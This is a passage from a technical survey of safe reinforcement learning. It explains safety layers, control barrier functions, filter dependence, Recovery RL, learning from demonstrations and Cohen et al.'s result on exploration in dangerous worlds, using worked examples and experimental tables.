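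With several controls, the layer makes the largest changes to those with the highest sensitivities. If two controls have sensitivities of 0.4 and 0.2 and the policy sets both to 1.0, the prediction is 1.4, which is 0.4 over the limit, and λ is 0.4 / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 2. The layer lowers the first control by 0.8 and the second by 0.4.

This takes three lines of code. Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible network that took both the state and the action as inputs. It corrected unsafe actions, but the layer had to search for each correction step by step, which was slow and needed careful tuning.

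### Tests with balls and spaceships

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks. In two, a ball chased a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds, along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, a spaceship fired its thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ended if the ball left its region or the ship's bow touched a wall. Before each task, the agent took random actions for 1,000 episodes to train the prediction networks.

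The researchers then trained DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous controls, in three ways: on its own, with a penalty near the boundaries and with the safety layer. They repeated each ten times. They recorded no violations with the safety layer. They tried six widths for the penalised zone, and a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every width. The best width differed from task to task.

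The spaceship learned to reach its target only with the layer. This is partly because the ship received no reward until it arrived, and each collision made it start over. Any method that prevented collisions would have had a large advantage in this task.

The count of zero also leaves out the 1,000 random episodes, which could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues compare such violations to reaching a conservative limit in an industrial plant, where a cautious controller takes over before any real damage. This defence applies to a plant with such a controller, but a robot without one would have to crash to collect the data. The published counts come from evaluation episodes run after each training episode, although Dalal and colleagues state that training was also free of violations.

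Records from normal operation would be a safer source of data, but they may not be varied enough, like those from the ordinary cooling controllers. The network's predictions were more accurate when the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode than when it picked a new action at every step, but the resulting layer protected the agent less well.

### Corners, curves and momentum

The formula corrects for only one constraint at a time, the one with the largest λ. Suppose a robot is 20 cm from a wall to the east and 20 cm from another to the north, and it proposes to move 50 cm east and 40 cm north. The eastward move needs the larger correction, so the layer shortens it to 20 cm and leaves the northward move unchanged. The robot then hits the northern wall. Dalal and colleagues had no trouble with corners in their tests. They suggest treating the distance to the nearest wall as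 a single signal where several limits meet, but they tried this only briefly, with two constraints in the simplest task.

The layer also assumes that, in any given state, doubling an action doubles its effect. The heat from an electric heater rises with the square of the current, so a straight line fitted to its data predicts too much heat at low currents and too little at high ones. The layer would then be most likely to leave unsafe actions uncorrected when they are strongest.

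Inertia is harder to deal with. Like the car near the cliff, a heavy machine has to start braking several steps ahead, but the layer checks only the next step. The formula also doesn't limit the corrected action, so when the layer does react, the correction may be stronger than the brakes can supply.

Dalal and colleagues handle inertia by setting the limit before the actual boundary. The ball's layer started correcting a tenth of the way in from each boundary. If a cart moves 15 cm a step towards a wall and its brakes can take 5 cm off that at each step, it will stop after another 10 + 5 cm, so a limit 15 cm before the wall is enough. At twice the speed it would need 75 cm, five times as much. A fixed margin large enough for a fast cart therefore restricts a slow one much more than necessary.

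*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested the safety layer on simulated drones, which have a lot of momentum. The method never learned the task, probably because the drone had too many variables and was too hard to keep safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies the layer as a method with probabilistic protection, which can occasionally miss an unsafe action.

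### A margin that may shrink only gradually

A control barrier function builds the necessary foresight into the quantity that the filter checks. It is a measure h of the safety margin, positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The filter requires that

h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(present state),

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.8, a robot 1 metre from a wall may come at most 20 cm closer in the next step, 16 cm in the one after that and 12.8 cm in the third. After ten steps it is still at least 10 cm away. Setting ρ to zero requires only that the next margin isn't negative. That is a one-step limit like Dalal and colleagues', and it would let the robot cover the whole metre at once.

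The function h qualifies as a barrier function only if every safe state has at least one action that meets the condition. Distance to the wall doesn't qualify for a heavy vehicle, because there may be no action that slows it enough at high speed. A better choice is the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. A vehicle moving at 4 metres a second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. If it is 5 metres from the wall, its margin is only 1 metre, so the filter already restricts it tightly. A one-step check on distance, with ten steps a second, wouldn't intervene until the vehicle was 40 cm from the wall.

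Whoever writes h therefore does the long-range prediction in advance, as a computer does for a shield, and must know how the machine moves. The filter still looks only one step ahead. The condition protects the machine only while the model is right and the motors can carry out the corrected action.

Engineers often write the same condition for continuous time, where h may not fall faster than α · h per second. If the action sets the robot's velocity directly, the condition is one linear constraint on the action, and the smallest correction has the same formula as in Dalal and colleagues' method.

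### Training with a filter and then removing it

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used barrier functions to train a humanoid robot in simulation, then ran the finished policy without a filter. On a real humanoid, a filter would have to work with noisy sensor readings and limited computing power. Simulators advance in small time steps, so Yang and colleagues proved that the continuous-time formula remains approximately valid there, with an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. The proof covers a point whose velocity the controller sets directly, not the full mechanics of a walking robot.

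During training, the filter corrects each unsafe action before the simulator carries it out. The policy also receives a penalty with two parts. The first grows with how far the proposed action would have violated the barrier condition. The second grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected actions, up to a maximum.

Yang and colleagues first tested each ingredient on a simple simulated robot that had to cross an area with obstacles. These are the success rates in 1,000 random layouts:

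| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The robot trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than a robot that had never had one. In this test, the penalty accounts for almost all of the finished policy's safety, since adding the filter raised success by less than a point. The difference grew to about four points when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning. Removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

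For the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, Yang and colleagues used two barrier functions: the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle, and the distance from the swinging foot to the next stair riser, to prevent stubbed toes. The real robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed 30 cm steps, where a policy from ordinary training clipped its feet and stumbled. These were demonstrations without success counts, so we can't tell from them how often the robot fails.

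The finished policy also does not keep the filter's mathematical guarantee. *HULK* (2026), which describes a humanoid that moves while applying force with its whole body, uses the same kind of training and acknowledges that the guarantee applies neither to its approximate training filter nor to the policy when it runs without the filter.

### Mistakes the learner never sees

The success rate was 38.7% because the safety layer can turn different proposals into the same action. In the earlier example, with a signal of 0.8, it turns every proposal above 0.4 into 0.4. Proposals of 1.0 and 5.0 then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to choose one over the other, or to propose 0.4 itself. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

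The effect of aliasing depends on how the training algorithm treats the filter. If the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, it must learn from experience that all these proposals lead to the same result. The algorithm can instead treat the filter as the last step of the policy and calculate how a small change in the proposal would affect the action. In the example, moving the proposal from 1.0 to 1.1 doesn't change the action, so the calculated slope is zero and learning stalls. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm in this second arrangement, although with suitable penalties the second arrangement could match or beat the first.

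The usual remedy is to penalise the policy more for larger corrections. Suppose the penalty is the square of the correction, and proposed actions of 1.0 and 0.5 are both corrected to 0.4. The penalties are then 0.36 and 0.01, so the policy can learn which mistake is worse.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how strong such a penalty has to be. Their simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted space, with a filter that planned 20 steps ahead. The highest possible return was 250:

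| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weight of 1, the policy earned the best return when the filter was on but was nearly useless without it. Raising the weight to 10 lowered that best return by about three points, but the return no longer depended on the filter. The drone still needed the filter to stay safe, because every policy broke the limits without it.

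Training with the filter kept violations to about 0.2% of steps, compared with at least 67% in ordinary training. The drone also reached 80% of its final return in a tenth of the steps, although each step took about five times as long to compute. Adding a filter only after training worked less well, because a policy trained without the filter keeps producing actions that the filter has to correct, which makes the drone jerk. On a real drone, such a policy scored 264 out of a possible 375, while the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.

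Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, partly to find out whether policies come to depend on their filters, and found that they sometimes do. In a two-dimensional simulation of spacecraft docking, one group of agents succeeded 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. A fixed penalty for each intervention changed these figures to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with the filter (89%) and without it (92%), and in a simpler pendulum task no agents became dependent. Even among agents trained with identical settings, dependence varied with the random numbers used in training. A designer who wants to remove the filter therefore has to test each finished policy without it first.

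Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the corrected action as though the policy had chosen it. This trains the policy on a safe action but gives it no information about the action it originally proposed. In the docking tests, these agents also did worse without the filter.

### Keeping the filter

A policy's dependence on the filter does no harm if the filter stays in place. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a perfect filter does not lower the long-run return that a safe policy can achieve. Such a filter intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the largest possible safe set. It leaves safe policies unchanged and makes every other policy safe. The best policy with the filter is therefore as good as the best safe policy, whatever it would have done on its own. Aliasing may still slow learning.

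Exact methods for computing a perfect filter stop working beyond about six continuous variables, which rules out most robots. Oh and colleagues therefore trained approximate filters in a simulator and tested them on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with the Car robot. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a cautious policy, and checked that the car could still come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. A second filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary agent committed. Agents with either filter earned returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered agents. As with Dalal and colleagues' layer, the counts exclude any violations during the filter's own training.

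*FAITH* (2026) follows the same approach. It leaves safety out of the policy's reward and trains the policy through a learned filter that stays active after training. The filter continues to learn from old data, including unsafe steps, so that it doesn't forget dangers the improving policy no longer encounters.

A permanent filter must also work in situations that were missing from its training. *CALOS* (2026) describes a layer that limits the tilt of a simulated drone to 60°. One version had no roll violations in normal flight. Another version was tested with the drone starting far from its intended path, which had never happened in training. The drone exceeded the limit for up to three steps in a row before recovering. Under a competing method, it flipped upside down and stayed over the limit for up to 27 steps.

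Sometimes the filter can't find a safe action close to the proposed one. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the robot's filter then discards the proposal and hands control to a separate policy trained only to keep the robot safe.

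## Retreating to a fallback policy: Recovery RL

When danger is near, a monitor can hand control to a fallback policy, which ignores the task and only keeps the machine safe. The separate policy in *Turning Safety into Competence* is a fallback policy, and so is the ordinary controller in Luo and colleagues' cooling plants. A fallback policy for the dock robot might back away from the edge for several moves before the robot resumes its route.

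In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a real four-legged robot this way. A recovery policy took over when the learning policy broke a safety constraint, and it handed control back once no further violation was expected. The robot improved the energy efficiency of its gait by 34% and learned a "catwalk" with its feet 40.9% closer together.

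### The last moment to switch

The fallback policy has to take over while it can still succeed, and that moment may come long before anything looks wrong. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also cause a vibration in the combustion chamber, called humming, that damages the turbine. At each step the agent raises the fuel *f* by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or keeps it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The humming *h* then becomes

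h_new = 2 × f_new × h,

or f_new / 5 if that is larger. Above half fuel, the humming therefore grows at every step, even while the agent is cutting the fuel. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and a reward below −1 counts as damage.

Suppose the fuel is at 0.95 and the fallback policy cuts it at every step. Whether the turbine survives depends on a tiny difference in the humming at the start:

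| Fuel | Humming if it starts at 0.40 | Humming if it starts at 0.45 | Damage above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 10.9 |
| 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 10.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.94 | 3.30 | 9.2 |
| 0.65 | 5.35 | 6.01 | 8.3 |
| 0.55 | 7.06 | 7.94 | 7.5 |
| 0.50 | 7.06 | – | 7.2 |

With a start at 0.40, the turbine narrowly avoids damage, but by 0.45 damage is unavoidable, even though the humming is only 4% of the damaging level. The reward at that moment is about 3.6, three times the best possible policy's average.

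Hans and colleagues call such states supercritical, meaning no policy can guarantee that the agent avoids damage from there. In a critical state, the agent can still stay safe, but at least one of its actions would cause damage or lead to a supercritical state. A monitor can't tell these states apart by measuring only the current humming. It has to estimate what would happen if the fallback took over after the next action.

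Their program therefore records the lowest reward that follows each action while the fallback policy retreats, and fits a curve to these records to predict this value for untried actions. The agent explores outwards from its starting state, trying every nearby action that looks safe before going further.

The experiments used two fallback policies. The first was a simple rule that raised the fuel at or below 0.4 and cut it otherwise, and the second learned from 324 steps of a teacher's control. Neither experiment caused any damage, and both collected enough data to learn an optimal policy. The learned fallback was worse at retreating, so the program ruled out some actions unnecessarily early and the agent explored a smaller area. The simulation was an easy case, with two variables and no randomness.

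### Learning when to retreat

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learn both the monitor and the fallback from data, which makes the approach usable when nobody can write down how the machine moves. A task policy pursues the reward and ignores safety. A recovery policy is the fallback. The monitor is a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the risk of a future violation after each action:

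Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) · γ_risk · E[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})].

Here c_t is 1 if the state s_t is a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the episode, so its score is 1. An action that is certain to cause a violation one step later scores γ_risk, and one certain to cause it two steps later scores γ_risk². Training adjusts the critic network to reduce the squared difference between its score for each recorded step and the right-hand side of the equation. Over many updates, high scores spread back from each recorded violation to the steps that led to it.

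The robot carries out the proposed action if the action's score is at or below a threshold ε_risk. Otherwise it carries out the recovery policy's action.

Together, γ_risk and the threshold determine how early the agent switches to the recovery policy. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.8 and the threshold to 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then scores 0.8^5, or 0.33, and triggers a retreat. A collision six steps away scores 0.26, too low to trigger one. The turbine that is certain to fail in eight steps would score only 0.17. A higher γ_risk gives earlier warning, but if it is too high, the critic gives high scores almost everywhere and no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones.

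Training works as follows:

1. Before the robot attempts the task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from past data that include violations.
2. At each step of the task, the task policy proposes an action, the critic scores it, and one of the two policies acts.
3. The program stores the step twice. The task policy's memory receives the *proposed* action, the reward and the next state. The safety memory, which also holds the past data, receives the action the robot *actually* took and whether a violation occurred.
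4. The task policy learns from the first memory, and the critic and recovery policy learn from the second.

Recovery RL records the action the task policy proposed, so the policy learns that such a proposal leads to a retreat. When the researchers recorded the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed its task.

The recovery policy comes in two versions. One learns directly to choose actions with low risk scores. The other uses a learned dynamics model to predict the results of many short sequences of actions, and follows the sequence with the lowest total risk score.

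### Tests in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran six simulated tasks, ten times each. In four, the agent had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles, and in one of these it saw only camera images. In the other two, a robot arm had to lift a red block out of a group without toppling any block, and in one of these a second arm moved through the workspace.

The experiments compared Recovery RL with an agent that ignored safety and with five other methods, including a fixed penalty and Lagrangian training. Except for the fixed penalty, these five used the same kind of safety critic and the same past data as Recovery RL, so the comparison mostly tests the separate recovery policy. The main measure was successes plus one, divided by violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method.

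Recovery RL also did well when successes and violations were counted separately, which is a useful check because a ratio doesn't show how many violations there were. It was among the safest methods in every task, and in all but the moving-arm task it succeeded about as often as the next best method or more often. The version with the dynamics model did much better at lifting blocks, perhaps because planning ahead makes up for some of the critic's errors.

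The physical test used a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate arms and imprecise cable controls. Guided by an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method, but the researchers compared it with only two others, Lagrangian training and the agent that ignored safety, and ran each method only three times.

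They also checked who was in control when violations happened. The ranges below cover the two versions of the recovery policy, and only the first was tried on the real robot:

| Task | Steps with a violation in the past data | Later violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,163 of 10,000 | 83–86% |
| Maze seen by camera | 3,466 of 20,000 | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block | 363 of 20,000 | 95–98% |
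| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 896 of 20,000 | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot | 649 of 6,000 | 0% |

When violations occurred in the ordinary block task, the critic had nearly always given a warning, but the warning came too late or the retreat failed. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the robot could respond to the warning by calling a person instead of retreating. On the surgical robot, though, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, which means the critic had not detected the danger and the robot would not have called anyone.

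### Retreating all the way to the start

A fallback policy can also reset a robot and its surroundings between training attempts, a job that often falls to a person. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a reset policy that earns reward for undoing what the task policy did. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, the reset policy's expected reward is its probability of success. Before each action, the program checks this value, and if it is too low, the attempt ends and the reset policy takes over.

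This method is a learned counterpart of Moldovan and Abbeel's rule that an explorer must be able to return home with a certain probability. It needs no past data, because the two policies learn together and the agent may go further as the reset policy improves. But the agent can recognise a dead end only after getting stuck in it or in a similar one, and a person has to reset the robot by hand each time it gets stuck. The method also needs a task with at least one fully successful outcome that the robot can undo, so it would not suit a robot that saws planks. Recovery RL doesn't have this requirement, because it retreats only to a nearby safe state.

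In simulation, a robot learning to push a puck eventually earned the same reward as with ordinary training but needed half as many manual resets. A runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and earned a much higher reward, because it no longer spent time stuck at the bottom until it was reset.

Eysenbach and colleagues usually used twenty networks to estimate the chance of returning, because a single network can be badly wrong in a state it wasn't trained on. With only one network, the pushing robot failed to learn and still needed many manual resets.

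### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deal with the same problem by training a single critic to exaggerate. They add a term to its training error:

α × (average score of recorded actions − average score of actions the current policy would choose).

Reducing this term lowers the scores of recorded actions and raises the scores of actions the policy currently chooses. For an action that is common in both groups, the two effects largely cancel. Scores rise most for actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried, and α controls the strength of this effect.

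Instead of using a separate fallback policy, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its own policy and takes the one with the lowest risk score. It therefore always has an action available, as with the Blocker in *Road Runner*.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance of failure after each policy update. Apart from sampling error, the bound is the designer's limit plus the overshoot term from the CPO theorem, minus Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's average overestimate. With the values used earlier for CPO, Δ would have to be about 1.4 to cancel the overshoot, which is more than the value of 1 given to certain failure. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

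In five simulated tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. CPO and a method adapted from Leave No Trace also eventually came close to zero failures per episode, but the conservative critic did so much sooner. Even with the limit set to zero, quite a few failures occurred early in training, because the critic started with no examples of failure and couldn't yet give high scores to the right actions.

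### What the threshold changes

Suppose the dock robot can reach its charger through a gap between two racks, with a 2% chance of an accident, or along the edge, with a 20% chance. It makes 1,000 attempts and tries each route half the time. For simplicity, γ_risk is 1 and the critic makes no errors, so each score equals the true risk. If a score is above the threshold, the recovery policy takes the robot safely back to the start.

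| Threshold | Routes allowed | Accidents | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Gap | 10 | 490 |
| 30% | Gap and edge | 110 | 890 |

With the threshold at 1%, the robot is perfectly safe but never learns to reach the charger. The middle setting has the best ratio of successes to violations, at about 45, compared with 8 for the loosest setting and 1 for the strictest. A designer who cannot accept ten accidents would still have to reject the middle setting.

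These figures depend on the critic's risk estimates as much as on the threshold. If the critic overestimates the risk of the gap as 6%, a threshold of 5% also blocks both routes. The robot then collects no data from inside the gap, so it has little chance of correcting the critic's error. If the critic instead estimates the risk of the edge as 4%, the same threshold allows both routes and leads to 110 accidents.

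Eysenbach and colleagues saw both effects in a small grid world. Their threshold is a minimum chance of return, so a *higher* value is more cautious. Raising it from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent. At larger values, agents that used the average or lowest of their networks' estimates never solved the task, while one that used the highest still explored well. Stricter limits also slowed learning in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' tests.

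### Retreating from the unfamiliar

A robot can also retreat when the critic has too little data to estimate risk reliably. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) built a critic that estimates both risk and model uncertainty with a single network, which is faster at each step than running several. The recovery policy takes over if either estimate reaches its threshold.

Learning to retreat by trial and error is dangerous because the practice has to happen close to failure. Shithil and Liu had people steer the robot out of near-failures by remote control, and trained the recovery policy on recordings of these rescues before the task began. The system had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based training in two simulated tasks and one real task, plugging in a USB connector.

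This robot also had the highest final success rate of the methods tested, although retreating from everything unfamiliar could easily stop a robot from learning. It had demonstrations of the task to learn from, so it probably needed to explore less than one without them. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that their system can't guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data. SOOPER, which combines a cautious policy with a learned dynamics model, has a proof of safety for its switching rule.

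### Where the failures come from

Recovery RL's violation counts exclude the violations in its past data. For the navigation tasks and the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these data by deliberately steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. This is acceptable when the obstacles are plastic and a person is in charge, but it would not be acceptable to crash a helicopter hundreds of times to train its critic.

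Recovery RL may need fewer examples, since it still worked well in the block task with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If violations were as common in the smaller set as in the full one, it contained only about 18. Training the critic and recovery policy before the task began was essential, but freezing them afterward did much less harm than skipping that early training.

Some organisations have records of past accidents, and an agent can learn from these without causing more. In *Divide and Conquer*, Zhu, Ying and Wei describe SEVPO, a method that learns both the task and the retreat from a fixed set of records, without exploration. It first learns cautious estimates of future cost and uses them to sort states into safe and unsafe. The policy then learns to earn as much reward as the constraint allows in safe states, and to ignore reward and take the lowest-cost escape path in unsafe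 ones. Training methods that treat all states alike can require the policy to satisfy the constraint even in unsafe states, where there may be no action that does so.

Zhu and colleagues used SEVPO to train a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, to handle changing surroundings using only recorded data. Because the robot did not act while learning, it did no damage. But an escape path learned this way is only as reliable as the recorded data from similar situations, and the robot cannot test a doubtful path before needing it. Recordings of successful demonstrations are safer to collect, but they contain no failures from which a critic could learn what to avoid.

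## Demonstrations and mentors

Successful demonstrations show a robot at least one way to do the task, although they contain no failures. The robot can stay close to that method and gradually improve on it. If the demonstrator is still available, the robot can also ask what to do in unfamiliar situations.

### Learning without deliberate exploration

Like R-MAX, an algorithm called E3 deliberately steers the agent towards states it doesn't know well, which could easily crash an autonomous helicopter. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent with a teacher's demonstration doesn't need this steering. A conference note, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, gives their algorithm in four steps:

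1. Record a person controlling the machine.
2. Use the records to build a dynamics model.
3. Find the policy that performs best in the model.
4. Try this policy on the machine. If it works well, stop. Otherwise, add the new records to the old ones and return to step 2.

The model learned from records of the teacher controlling the system, so it predicts the results of the teacher's actions well. The best policy in the model should therefore perform at least about as well there as the teacher's. If that policy does as well in reality, the agent has matched the teacher. If it does worse, the agent has reached states where the model was wrong, and the new records help correct the model for those states.

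Abbeel and Ng's proof covers environments with a finite number of states and those with linear dynamics. Their algorithm scales polynomially with the number of states in the first case and the number of state variables in the second. The agent eventually performs nearly as well as the teacher or better, which may still be far from the best possible.

This result is about learning and doesn't prevent accidents. Suppose the demonstrations take the dock robot on a detour and contain no information about the drop to the south. If the model wrongly predicts that the floor continues there, the best policy in the model may drive the robot straight over the edge, even though the robot was not exploring on purpose. One fall corrects the model, which is acceptable if somebody can put the robot back on the dock, but a helicopter's first wrong prediction may destroy it.

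### Planning back to states that have worked before

A robot can reduce this danger by never planning to end up far from where it has already succeeded. Before their work on Recovery RL, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019) built a planner on this principle in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*. The robot keeps a record of states from which it has completed the task at least once, beginning with states from the demonstrations. The record is a practical stand-in for a safe set, though one success from a state doesn't prove that the robot will always succeed from there.

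People supply a program that checks whether a state is allowed. Before each action, the robot does the following:

1. It generates many short sequences of actions and simulates each one several times, using five neural networks that learned the dynamics from the demonstrations and later runs.
2. It discards a sequence if any of its simulations ends further than a distance α from every recorded state.
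3. It also discards a sequence if too many of its simulations violate a constraint. A number β sets the share that must be free of violations.
4. It looks for the remaining sequence with the fewest expected steps to the goal, including a learned estimate of the steps left at the end of the sequence. It carries out the first action and then plans again.

Only the end of a planned sequence has to be near a recorded state. If the dock robot plans five moves ahead, it can leave the demonstrated route to cut a corner, as long as the plan should bring it back to the route by the fifth move. This prevents it from entering an unfamiliar part of the dock if it would still be there after five moves. After a successful run, the squares it crossed are added to the record, so later plans can end on them.

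The distance α is hard to choose. When Thananjeyan and colleagues made it too small, the robot could barely explore, and when they made it too large, the robot entered unsafe areas early in training.

In four simulated navigation tasks, three of which had obstacles, SAVED never violated a constraint. It succeeded more often than other reinforcement learning methods that received the same demonstrations and reward. When the researchers removed the requirement to end near a recorded state, the success rate fell sharply, especially around obstacles. They usually supplied 50 or 100 demonstrations, but 20 were enough in one obstacle task.

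### Tying a knot with a surgical robot

The physical tests used the da Vinci Research Kit, the surgical robot later used in the Recovery RL experiments. In the main test, one arm had to wrap a thread around the other as part of tying a knot, while the second arm followed a fixed routine. The 100 demonstrations were hand-coded movements with small random errors added. They were slow but successful, and the learning arm had to stay within 1 cm of them while trying to finish faster. In a second test, the robot had to trace a figure of eight under a similar limit.

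| Task | Steps in demonstrations | Steps after learning | Success rate during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knot | 34 | 22 | Over 75% |
| Figure of eight, first part | 40 | 26 | Over 80% |
| Figure of eight, second part | 40 | About 32 | Over 80% |

The 50 training runs for the knot took about an hour, and the finished policy succeeded in all 20 trials. The two comparison methods succeeded in less than 5% of their training runs. One, a similar planner without the record of successful states, rarely broke the 1 cm limit. The other, which learned from penalties, broke it almost every time.

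Thananjeyan and colleagues describe SAVED's violations on the robot as occasional. A violation ended the run and counted as a failure, so fewer than a quarter of the knot-tying runs can have had one. The researchers set β to 0.8, so the robot could accept a plan even if a fifth of its simulations left the permitted path. They found that some risk was useful because the path was narrow. That risk is reasonable when a violation means straying from a demonstrated path in a laboratory, but β would have to be much higher if a violation meant cutting a patient.

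The figure of eight also revealed a weakness in the record. Its path crosses itself in the middle, and the robot found a shortcut to the end instead of tracing the whole figure. A recorded state shows that the robot can reach the goal from there, but not which parts of the task remain. The researchers had to split the figure into two parts and train the robot on each separately.

SAVED needs roughly the same starting state each time and a fixed, known goal. Its way of measuring distance to recorded states also suits only problems with few variables, and all of these tasks had fewer than 17. These conditions fit repetitive jobs such as assembly or suturing better than navigating an unfamiliar building.

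### Working out what the demonstrator avoided

SAVED's users have to write down the constraints themselves. Sometimes a robot can infer them from the demonstrations, because a competent person who passes up a reward often has a reason. If every demonstration takes the dock robot to its charger in fourteen moves when a direct route takes ten, the detour loses four points, which suggests that something is wrong with the direct route.

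However, the demonstrations don't show what is wrong. The danger may be a single square or the whole southern edge, or the demonstrator may not have known about the shortcut. A robot that forbids everything it hasn't seen anyone do will be safe but can only copy what it has seen. If it forbids too little, it may drive off the dock.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents an algorithm called SafeQIL. The agent observes the rewards and a set of safe demonstrations but never sees the constraints or their costs. SafeQIL scores each action in each state by its "promise", which combines expected reward with an assessment of how safe the states are. The policy favours the most promising behaviour, judged against the demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros report that SafeQIL compares well with earlier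 methods on difficult benchmark tasks. The method explicitly balances caution against higher-reward routes that may include unsafe steps, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will respect the hidden constraints.

### Why trying everything is fatal

Demonstrations cover only part of the world, and something better may lie outside them. An agent that wants a guarantee of eventually finding the best policy has to keep looking. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this guarantee has a terrible price in a dangerous world. Their argument runs as follows:

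1. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* in every environment that a computer could simulate. This means that its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could achieve from wherever it then is.
2. The real environment has no heaven, meaning that the agent can't get close to the maximum reward for the rest of time.
3. Suppose the agent meets some situation again and again but stops trying a certain course of action there after *n* attempts. A computer could simulate an environment that looks exactly like the real one so far, but in which attempt *n* + 1 brings maximum reward for ever. In that environment, the agent would fall short of the best policy for ever, which contradicts the first premise. The agent must therefore keep trying everything without end.
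4. Suppose opportunities for the agent to destroy itself also keep recurring, and each attempt has at least some fixed chance ε of doing so. With ε at 5%, the chance of survival is at most 36% after 20 attempts and 0.6% after 100. As the attempts continue, it falls to zero.

So, with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that a capable agent in the real world could lose these opportunities only by losing many other abilities. This wouldn't apply to a chess program, which never had such opportunities.

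The theorem's first premise is the most questionable, because it sets a strange standard of success. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet the standard by doing as well as any agent could from inside the trap. The standard also prevents the agent from ever dismissing a far-fetched possibility. And because the theorem concerns only what happens in the limit, it doesn't establish when the disaster would occur.

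An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives no reward until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on, but the agent believes there is a 50% chance that it will never give any. At the start, the agent believes there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives a reward, and one try is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the first action on the same scale, so the agent stops exploring. It would miss a reward that began at step 5,000. Cohen and colleagues think giving up is reasonable in view of their theorem.

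### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, called Mentee, that never explores by itself. It either takes the action it currently believes is best or hands control to a mentor for that step. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the harm they fear.

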